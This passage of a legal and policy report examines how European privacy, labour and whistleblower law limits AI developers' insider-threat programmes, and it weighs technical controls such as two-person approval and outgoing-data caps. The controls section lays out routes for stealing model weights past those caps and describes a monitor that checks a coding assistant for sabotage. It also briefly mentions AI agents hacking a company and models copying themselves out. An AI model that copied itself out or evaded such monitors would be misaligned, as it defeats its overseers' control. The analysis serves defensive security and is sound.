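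Having a person sign off on a decision is not enough to avoid the rule on automated decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its platform for alleged fraud were automated, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them. The Court of Justice went further that year in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it.

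A security team that locks out everyone above a certain score would have difficulty showing that a person made each decision. It should have an investigator who can look at other evidence, hear the employee and overrule the score, and who sometimes does overrule it. Temporarily blocking an account while someone checks a large transfer is easier to defend because the block is short and reversible.

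Britain relaxed its version of the rule on fully automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British employers may take such decisions if they tell the person and let them contest the result with a human, but stricter conditions apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, which staff messages often contain.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of their connection with the whistleblower. Almost everyone whom security agencies call an insider could therefore also make a protected report.

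To be protected under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers, such as product safety, data protection or network security. The whistleblower's motive does not matter. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act, such as a developer's failure to meet the Act's duties for the most capable models.

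The directive provides three channels.

- Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal one. It has to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months of that.
- A reporter may go straight to a public authority instead. The AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025, which accepts anonymous reports.
- Going public, including through the press, is protected only in narrower circumstances. Either an authority has already received the report and not acted properly in time, or the reporter has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, retaliation by the employer or a cover-up.

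Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, only the staff who handle a report may learn the reporter's identity without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court proceedings. The directive bans retaliation, including threats and attempts. If an employer dismisses a reporter afterwards, it must prove that it had another good reason. In France, revealing a whistleblower's identity can lead to two years in prison.

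The directive does not expressly forbid an employer from looking for the source of a newspaper story. But a search that uncovers a confidential report breaches the duty of secrecy, and a search meant to punish a protected source is a step towards retaliation. British financial regulators have penalised the search itself. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying, unsuccessfully, to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. Those rules applied to bankers, and no equivalent covers AI developers.

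Many safety concerns fall outside the directive because they involve no breach of EU law. For example, a researcher might believe that a lawful release is reckless. Irish and British law also protect reports of danger to someone's health or safety, and French law covers threats to the public interest, even if no one has broken a rule. Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute, and its parliament rejected a bill in 2020. Swiss courts expect staff to report internally first, then to an authority, and to go public only as a last resort. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's researchers in Zurich therefore have less protection than their colleagues in the EU.

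Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, sometimes protects whistleblowers when other laws do not. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), an employee of the accountancy firm PwC had given a journalist tax documents about its clients, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10, although the documents revealed no illegal conduct, because the public interest in the debate over corporate tax outweighed the harm to the firm.

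### When the leaked information is a trade secret

A grievance does not make it lawful for an employee to copy an employer's secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets companies sue over unlawful disclosure, but it protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity in order to serve the general public interest. It also protects staff who pass secrets to their representatives, if the representatives need them to do their job.

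The Whistleblower Directive treats a qualifying report as a lawful disclosure even if it contains trade secrets, provided the reporter has reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could send the AI Office the results of a suppressed safety test, but she could not normally justify sending it the model weights, let alone sending them to a competitor. The directive also does not protect someone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

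This limits how far a spy could exploit whistleblower law. It also means that an employer usually has to know what someone disclosed, to whom and why before it can tell whether the disclosure was protected, so identifying the person first is the wrong order.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over handling information. The company said its investigation had "confirmed" that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It alleged repeated violations but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

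In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of an article in The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that was examining how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. He says that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email. Wang says that the company had granted the access for recruitment and failed to remove it when asked, and that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

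OpenAI says it agrees with the group's recommendations on outside scrutiny. In an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns. There is no public evidence that the leak-search tool played any part in the firings.

OpenAI has confidential information to protect. Some of its staff were raising concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The company also has a legal reason to prevent leaks, because information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A researcher who tells a reporter how a new model works may help competitors and hostile states, even without intending to.

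Korbak and colleagues argue that abrupt, unexplained dismissals make the remaining staff afraid to raise problems, even though they are the first to see the risks. A tool that searches staff Slack messages could have the same effect even if nobody is dismissed. European law adds to the problem because employers have to tell staff about the tool, and staff who know about it have a reason not to write down their concerns.

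If the three had worked in Dublin, contacting METR would not by itself have made them whistleblowers under the directive, because METR is neither an internal channel nor a public authority. But if one of them had reported a legal breach internally before being dismissed, OpenAI would have had to prove its reasons for the dismissal, and an unspecified pattern of misconduct would have been hard to prove. The clear rules the group requested on working with outside organisations would also help the company, because it could more easily prove that someone had broken them, often without reading anyone's messages.

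### Pursuing a leak without exposing a reporter

A European developer can still investigate leaks. It reduces the danger to protected sources by examining the published information first and people last.

1. Someone outside the security team, preferably an independent lawyer, reads the article and decides whether it could reveal a legal breach or a danger to the public. If it could, the company deals with the problem and does not look for the source.
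2. If the article reveals only commercial secrets, such as an unreleased product's design, the security team identifies the files that contain them.
3. The team checks access and transfer logs for those files alone, over a limited period, with codes in place of names.
4. A lawyer or senior manager restores a name only for a specific reason, such as a large upload to a personal account the night before publication, and writes that reason down.
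5. The team searches that person's messages only if the logs and an interview leave the question open. It leaves out messages to lawyers, doctors, staff representatives, regulators and the reporting channel.
6. If the person claims to have made a protected report, the team stops until someone independent has examined the claim.

AI could help with the second step by finding documents that match the article without opening anyone's mailbox. The company should block the tool's access to the reporting channel and its case files, because the model might not follow an instruction to ignore them.

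This procedure will miss some leaks, especially research ideas that someone passes on in conversation or figures that a careful source retypes from memory. The developer gives up some chance of finding the source, although a search of messages would often miss these leaks too.

Leaks to the press are hardest to handle when an article mixes a safety concern with a genuine secret. An article might reveal both a skipped test and the training method that made the test necessary. The same person probably disclosed both, so the company cannot search for the source of the secret without also finding the whistleblower. Instead, it could ask the newspaper to withhold technical details, or change its plans to assume that competitors now know the method. If it searches anyway, it may have to prove in court that it punished the person only for disclosing the secret.

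## Security rules that require staff vetting and detection

A developer must protect its models from theft even if it stops trying to identify a newspaper's source. The EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the most capable models to keep them secure, and a voluntary code of practice under the Act encourages measures against insiders, including background checks and integrity tests for some staff. Privacy and labour law limit how employers may carry out these checks.

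### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention staff, but the Act's preamble lists model theft, unauthorised access and accidental leaks among the dangers to consider. The cybersecurity duty applies wherever the company keeps the weights, including California and London.

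The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turned this general duty into specific measures. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta refused to sign.

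The Code is voluntary. Following it helps a developer show compliance with Article 55, but under the Code's own terms this is not conclusive evidence. A signatory may replace a listed security measure with another if it explains to the AI Office how the replacement achieves the same objective. Meta, which has not signed the Code, has the same duty under Article 55 and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

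The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to improve its security, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. A signatory that never introduced background checks now needs a convincing explanation. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

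The Code's security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, a developer's older models fall outside the commitment, so the Code is a poor justification for strict checks on engineers who handle only those models.

### The measures that affect staff

The Code includes four measures that directly affect the people who work for a developer.

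- Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access.
- Training in how to recognise and report insider threats.
- Periodic "personnel integrity testing", which the Code does not define.
- Endpoint detection, intrusion detection (software that looks for signs of an attack on a network or machine) or both, on all networks and devices, with a security team to deal with the alerts.

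Staff training raises few privacy problems unless it encourages people to report colleagues for their politics, debts or foreign relatives. A course can avoid this by teaching them to report actions, such as copying a weights file without explanation.

The Code requires alerts when someone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage, which is asset monitoring. It does not list behaviour analytics, keystroke recording, screen recording or the reading of messages. To deal with sabotage, it requires developers to check training data for tampering, which they can do without monitoring the people who might tamper with it. Its insider threat list also covers AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

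A developer could answer that the list is a minimum. Under the Code, signatories set their own security goal, which names the attackers they intend to withstand, and are expected to keep up with the state of the art. A company that wants to withstand foreign intelligence services might therefore call behaviour analytics necessary. But the Code also recognises that other EU laws complement it, so the developer would still need to justify the software under the GDPR and could not tell a works council that the Code required it.

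### Whether NIS2 covers AI developers

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. AI development is not a listed sector, so the directive covers an AI developer only if it also does something on the list. Google does, as a cloud provider and a search engine. A company that mainly sells access to its own models may also be covered, because the directive's definition of cloud computing is broad enough to include some software that customers use remotely, and a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. NIS2 does not apply in Britain or Switzerland.

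The directive requires covered organisations to have policies on "human resources security" and access control, and to train their staff. A Commission regulation of October 2024 adds detail for cloud providers, search engines and some other digital companies. These companies must decide which roles only vetted people may hold and complete the vetting before a person starts. The checks must comply with applicable law and be proportionate to the risk. The companies must also log events on their systems, which can include log-ins, use of administrator accounts, network traffic and entry to buildings.

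These rules give Google a firmer reason to log staff activity than anything in Article 55 does, but they do not require a company to combine the logs into a score for each employee.

### Whether a security duty justifies monitoring

Legal obligation is one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and it is more convenient for an employer than legitimate interest. An employer relying on it does not have to weigh its needs against those of each person affected, and employees cannot object under Article 21. Developers therefore have a motive to present monitoring as required by the AI Act.

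Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a legal obligation can justify processing personal data only if it comes from EU or national law, and that law must determine the purpose of the processing and be proportionate. The Article 29 Working Party wrote in 2014 that the organisation must also have no choice about complying, so voluntary commitments do not count. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate security without specifying any data about staff, and the Code is voluntary and lets signatories replace its measures. On this reading, neither creates a legal obligation specific enough to justify monitoring employees.

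The developer's best counter-argument is that a law need not describe every use of data. The preamble to NIS2 states that processing for network security can rest on a legal obligation, as far as it is necessary and proportionate. A company also probably could not protect its weights adequately without knowing who opens them. A court might accept this argument for an access log on the weights. It is much less likely to accept it for software that scores everyone's working hours, because many developers could meet Article 55 without such software.

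The safer course is to rely on legitimate interest and cite Article 55 as evidence that the interest is serious. The duty then adds weight to the employer's side of the balancing test, but the test still applies.

Two national rules further limit how far developers can rely on Article 55 of the EU AI Act to monitor staff. The UK GDPR recognises only legal obligations under domestic law, so Article 55 cannot be the legal obligation that justifies monitoring staff in London. In Germany, a works council loses its right to negotiate over a monitoring system only where a statute already decides the matter. Article 55 leaves the choice of software to the developer, so a works council in Munich can still negotiate over endpoint detection.

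### What a background check may cover

Background checks range from confirming a degree to interviewing neighbours. Checking identity, qualifications, past jobs and the right to work is usually lawful and probably the most useful part, because someone a foreign intelligence service has placed in a company may have a false history. A criminal record check finds people with convictions, which a competent spy is unlikely to have.

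Article 10 of the GDPR allows a private employer to process data about criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Consent and legitimate interest are not enough on their own. The Code does not provide this authorisation, so whether a developer may check criminal records depends on the country. The rule also applies to enquiries made by telephone. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), a company had asked a Finnish court orally about a person's criminal proceedings, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR covers oral disclosure of information from the court's files.

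Nationality checks raise a separate problem because EU law prohibits employers from discriminating between EU citizens on the basis of nationality. The Court of Justice applied this rule to a private employer in *Angonese* (2000). Protection for non-EU citizens, such as Chinese or American engineers, depends mainly on national law.

| Country | Criminal records | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Any employer can ask for a basic certificate of unspent convictions (those that the law still requires people to disclose); fuller checks are for listed jobs | Discrimination is unlawful, with an exception for proportionate national security measures |
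| Ireland | Police vetting is mainly for work with children and vulnerable adults; making candidates request their own police file is an offence | Discrimination is unlawful |
| France | An employer can ask to see a limited extract if the job justifies it, but should not keep a copy | Discrimination is unlawful |
| Germany | An employer can ask about convictions that matter for the job | The equality statute covers ethnic origin, which a rule about passports can indirectly affect |
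| Switzerland | Questions must concern suitability for the job | Private employers face no general ban, but the free movement agreement with the EU protects EU citizens |

An employer may generally ask whether someone has the right to work in the country, but it should not treat their nationality as evidence of disloyalty. It can ask everyone who will have access to the model weights the same questions about other jobs, payments from competitors and obligations to a foreign government. Such questions were relevant to Linwei Ding, but he denied having another job when Google asked.

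Under the Working Party's 2017 opinion, an employer may not assume that it can use a candidate's social media profile just because the profile is public, and should look only at what is relevant to the job. Searching through years of a researcher's posts would also reveal political opinions or religion, which Article 9 protects.

The Code's wording limits checks to people with access to unreleased weights and administrators who could give themselves access, which leaves out most sales and finance staff. The phrase "might reasonably obtain" could be read more broadly, so an employer should write down which roles fall under it and why. The employer could then check only the person it intends to appoint, and record that the check was satisfactory instead of keeping the documents.

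### What an integrity test could lawfully be

In the Code, "integrity test" seems to mean a drill, because the Code gives periodic testing as a way to validate a developer's defences against insiders. Police forces often use the term for a staged temptation, such as leaving cash where an officer will find it, and recruiters use it for questionnaires that try to measure honesty.

In a drill, a tester might ask an engineer to send a dummy weights file to an outside address, or ask a colleague to approve a copy without the proper paperwork. The developer learns whether the engineer reports the request and whether its systems block the transfer. This can be lawful if the company tells staff that it runs such drills, though it need not give the dates, and records results by team. It should not discipline someone for a single failure. If a developer tests 50 honest employees twice a year and they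 fail 4% of the tests, it will record four failures a year, none of them by a thief.

Secretly testing a researcher by offering a bribe would be much harder to justify. Germany, Ireland and Britain largely confine covert monitoring to cases of suspected wrongdoing, but employers run periodic tests without suspicion. The developer might also learn little, since a spy already paid by someone else can refuse the bribe and report it.

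Questionnaires raise the same problems as personality screening, and a German employer needs its works council's agreement to use standard ones. Lie detectors are a poor choice even in the United States, where a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using them. An AI lie detector that judged honesty from a person's face or voice would probably violate the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work.

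### Endpoint detection on every device

Endpoint detection is the easiest of the intrusive measures to defend, because it mainly looks for malicious software and the Code calls for it or something similar. The employer still chooses the settings, and can limit analysts to the events around an alert and leave out web page titles. The Code describes a security team that monitors alerts and responds to breaches, which does not require browsing the records of a device that has raised no alert.

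The requirement covers "all networks and devices", which is awkward if staff read work email on their own phones. Installing security software on a private phone would expose the employee's private life, and often their family's. A developer can avoid this by providing work phones and blocking private ones from its systems.

The Code also requires a developer to send an initial report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its weights. The report covers the chain of events and the causes. The developer must keep its documentation for at least five years, but the Code allows redactions where other EU law requires them. The developer can therefore delete the names of staff whom it checked and cleared.

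### Pressure from Washington

The American government has offered AI developers help with vetting but has not publicly ordered them to vet their staff. President Trump signed the main document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in June. It concerns AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and gave officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint security tests and "assisting with personnel vetting".

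An executive order from the same month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary scheme that would give the government early access to frontier models, subject to "insider-risk" requirements. Because the wording attaches those requirements to the government's access, they seem to protect the developer's model while officials are using it, not to regulate the developer's own staff.

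On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any country or release them to any foreign person, including inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its own foreign staff from them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but it could impose similar ones on another model. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

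On 29 September, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force. Its members include the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

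Security demands could become stricter. After the arrest over the recording device at OpenAI, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026).

### What an American developer can apply in Europe

Just Security recommends that labs vet staff according to their access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, which looks at foreign influence and financial vulnerability and continues after hiring. This grading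 fits European law well because it imposes the heaviest checks on the fewest people, but several of the checks do not fit it well.

| American practice | Position in Europe |
|---|---|
| Checking names against sanctions lists | Lawful for lists that bind the European employer; an American list alone is not a legal obligation under the GDPR |
| Removing access because of nationality | Usually unlawful discrimination |
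| Asking about foreign contacts | Possible for the most sensitive roles, if everyone in the role answers the same questions and they concern conflicts of interest, not family origins |
| Checking finances and police records continuously | Very hard to justify without a national law that authorises it |
| Logging what staff type into unreleased models, and the answers | Content monitoring, so it needs clear notice and a narrow scope, such as tests meant to produce weapons information |
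| Keeping a counterintelligence file secret from the employee | Only where national law provides an exception to the right of access |

American disclosure rules already complicate secret vetting. In California, an employer that uses an outside firm for certain background reports must disclose the scope of the inquiry, obtain written authorisation and let the person request a copy. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. The GDPR's right of access goes further, since it also covers notes that the employer's own staff write.

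Under one American proposal, the government would keep sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. An employer vetting an engineer in Dublin would still have to send her details to a US agency. The GDPR requires a legal basis and a ground for that transfer, and a demand from a foreign authority is not enough by itself. If the employer then refused her access, it would struggle to defend a decision it could not explain to her or to a tribunal.

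Export controls create the hardest conflict because an American company cannot ignore them. If the Commerce Department repeated its June demand, a lab's London and Zurich offices could need a licence before any of their staff used the new model. The lab could suspend access for a whole office until it had the licence, which would treat American and Chinese engineers alike. If the licence then excluded Chinese nationals, the British subsidiary would have to choose between breaking the licence terms and defending a discrimination claim. It could invoke the national security exception in British equality law, but it would have to persuade a tribunal that the exclusion was proportionate, and the American licence condition would not be enough to prove that.

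## Security measures that reduce the need to watch people

Under European law, monitoring is generally hard to justify if a less intrusive measure would work as well, so every control that stops people copying model weights weakens the case for watching staff. If an engineer cannot send the weights anywhere, the developer gains little from scoring her working hours for signs of risk, and a regulator or works council can point that out.

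Under recital 39 of the GDPR, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. A developer therefore need not adopt every conceivable control, such as one that would bring research to a halt. Strong controls can help a developer defend the monitoring it keeps, because it can identify the kinds of theft that those controls would not stop.

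Technical controls also create personal data, since an approval system has to store who requested access to a protected file and who approved it. But staff who neither request nor approve access do not appear in these records.

### Fewer readers and fewer copies

The cheapest control is to let fewer people read the file. For most work with a model, RAND recommends interfaces that resist copying. A researcher could send prompts to the model, or start an approved type of experiment on the server, and receive only the results. Someone who cannot read the file cannot copy it by mistake or hand it to a blackmailer. This control requires no personal data beyond a list of who has access and when they received it. It also shrinks the group that might need closer monitoring. In the earlier example of a 3,000-person company, monitoring a smaller group cut false alarms from 360 a year to 6.

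Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force preparing the strongest protections for American AI companies, said in the talk *Security* that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops.

Access should also expire. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits what a hacker can do with stolen credentials. A developer could also grant access for a single job, such as four hours to repair a storage fault, so that the record shows who had access, for what job and for how long. Expiry protects employees too. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety staff OpenAI dismissed, blames the disputed opening of an executive's email partly on access that the company had failed to remove.

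A register of every copy of the weights lists where each one is, why it exists, which team is responsible and when that team must delete it. It need not name individuals. The register helps prevent copies from being forgotten, for example on a poorly protected server after an experiment. Software can search the company's storage for unregistered copies by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. The search will miss a copy that a thief has encrypted or altered, because any change to the file produces a different fingerprint.

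The register should include copies that the company legitimately shares with outsiders. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, involving Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral with early customers, so monitoring their own staff would probably not have prevented either leak.

### Two-person authorisation

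Under two-person authorisation, an engineer who wants to copy the weights to a test server submits a request with a reason, and the system blocks the copy until a second authorised person approves it. This stops a lone thief, or a hacker who has taken over one account. The system records two names, a reason and a time. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to its weights. A stricter rule would require approval for each copy, because someone with approved access could otherwise make several.

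The control depends on how carefully the approver checks each request. Anthropic's employees usually have to approve any command from its coding assistant, Claude Code, that is not on their list of allowed commands. Anthropic concluded that their checks seem weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, and it thinks this is because nearly all the commands they see are harmless. A manager who receives thirty requests a day to copy weights would probably start approving them automatically too. Such requests need to be rare, which is another reason to keep the list of people who can read the weights short.

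Two insiders can also collude, or a senior researcher can pressure a junior one. Choosing the approver at random from another team makes both harder.

### Encryption and protected hardware

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and at that moment an administrator of the machine may be able to read them from its memory.

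Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the administrator of the machine that processes it. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that the administrator cannot read, and produces a signed statement of which software is running inside. A separate key service compares the statement with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match. The process records machines and programs, and has to identify only the people who change the approved list.

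Developers cannot yet rely on this completely. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society which security projects matter most. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module built to hold weights ranked eighth, both as work still to do. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations, although its main business is not hardware. Until such hardware is in general use, some administrators will probably be able to reach the weights even if the access list excludes them.

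### A worked limit on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying its "multi-terabyte" model weights takes longer and is easier to notice.

A model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, sending out a full copy takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

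| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second (an uncapped data centre link) | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

The delay gives someone time to react. With the 10-megabit cap, an alert set at 20 gigabytes of unexplained traffic goes off after about four and a half hours. By then the thief has 1% of the file, which is too little of the model to be of much use.

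A thief could halve the time to about nine days by storing each weight in half a byte, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. If the cap applied to each account separately, a thief with twenty accounts could finish in 22 hours, so the cap has to cover the whole system.

A cap is harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. If 100,000 customers each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the replies add up to 160 megabits a second, and the cap cannot be lower than that. A thief who could disguise the weights as replies could copy them out at that rate in 28 hours. The developer could route all replies through a gateway that matches each one to a customer's request and rejects any that are implausibly long. The developer could also keep the copies of the weights used for training and research behind the much lower cap.

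A cap on data transfers measures the traffic on a connection without needing users' names, and an investigator looks up an account only after an alert. Of all the controls on copying, it probably gives the most protection for the least personal data. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of a data centre, and a pocket-sized drive can easily hold 2 terabytes, so the developer also has to disable the ports on the machines there and record who enters the room.

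### Blocking unapproved devices

Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing its model weights. Its systems block sensitive operations requested from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Its cloud storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage the company doesn't control.

The Code of Practice calls for alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. If the developer also blocks such copies, an alert means that someone tried to make one, which has hardly any ordinary explanation. The alert needs to record only the account, device, file and time, far less data than behaviour analytics stores.

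Anthropic also allows only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices, which blocks malicious programs however they arrive. This reduces what endpoint detection must cover. The employer still sees which programs staff tried to open, but has no reason to keep that list for long.

### Controls against sabotage

Sabotage calls for different controls, which examine changes to code and data, whoever makes them.

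Mandatory code review means that nobody can change shared code until a colleague has read and approved the change. It might have caught tampering like that alleged at ByteDance, if the intern made it in shared code. It also helps against outsiders using a real employee's account. According to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026 and proved it by submitting a harmless change to the company's internal code. This seems to be the break-in that *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes as part of a bug-hunting programme. Where review is mandatory, such a change would not take effect without a colleague's approval, but it would be recorded under the name of an employee who had done nothing.

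Developers can require each engineer to sign code changes with a secret key, ideally held on a small hardware device, and have the server reject anything unsigned. A hacker with only a stolen password then cannot submit code in the engineer's name. The developer can also check that the program it runs was built from the code reviewers approved, in case a saboteur has altered the finished program. Reviews and signatures record who wrote what and when, information most software teams already keep. The main privacy risk is that a manager uses these records to rank engineers by output.

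Review slows down as the amount of code grows, and Anthropic has started to use AI for some of this work. According to its February report, a supervising model examined at least 10% of the coding assistant's edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. In a test on 187 simulated records of subtle attacks, the supervisor caught 91%. In real use, neither the supervisor nor the staff found anything that contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic fears.

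Anthropic built this system to catch a misbehaving AI model, so its test results are weak evidence about human saboteurs. But the records presumably include employees' requests to the assistant, so the system also counts as content monitoring of staff. A European office would have to tell employees about it and could not quietly reuse the records for disciplinary cases.

When a team approves a training dataset, the system stores the dataset's fingerprint and compares it with a new one just before training. A mismatch shows that the data changed after approval, and nobody has to look at who opened the dataset. This check cannot detect data that were already harmful when the team approved them. To find such data, the developer has to sample new data, record where they came from, and train a small model on them to see whether it behaves oddly.

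Thiergart warned that covert sabotage may act only gradually and still waste a great deal of computing power. A company that keeps clean copies of earlier code, data and partly trained models can go back to a point before the damage. These copies contain no personal data beyond what is in the training material.

Another measure, mandatory holidays, places no burden on employees. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, lists it along with job rotation, because irregularities often surface when the usual person is away. Employees in the EU already have a right to at least four weeks' paid leave a year, so the employer only has to make sure that a colleague really takes over the work.

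### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for model weights, each named after the strongest attacker its defences would probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research ideas. They add measures to protect those ideas, and the right-hand column lists some that directly affect staff.

| Level | Attacker | Added measures for research ideas |
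|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Endpoint detection on key devices |
| 2 | One skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures; whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Behaviour analytics, data loss prevention, spot checks on staff |
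| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Two-person access, strict travel rules, a duty to report relationships |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

A European employer could not simply work through this table from top to bottom. In the levels for protecting ideas, behaviour analytics comes one level before two-person access, but the GDPR requires the employer to consider the less intrusive measure first. A duty to report relationships would also reveal employees' sexual orientation, which is special category data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their scale descriptive and leave each company to decide what is worth protecting. The levels also rest on the judgement of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study, only two of whom were insider threat specialists, and the 20 who contributed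 to the later one. Neither study measured how many thieves a given level stops.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3 in 2026. On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), the reviews placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*) describes both as below level 3. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

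In a May 2025 report on its stronger safeguards, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth, procedures for approving changes, control of the software on staff devices and two-party authorisation. Its February 2026 report described ten controls, including central logging with automatic detection of anomalies. The ten controls are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. The report excludes "sophisticated insiders", a group Anthropic defines by access rather than skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the controls would stop the staff who could most easily copy the weights.

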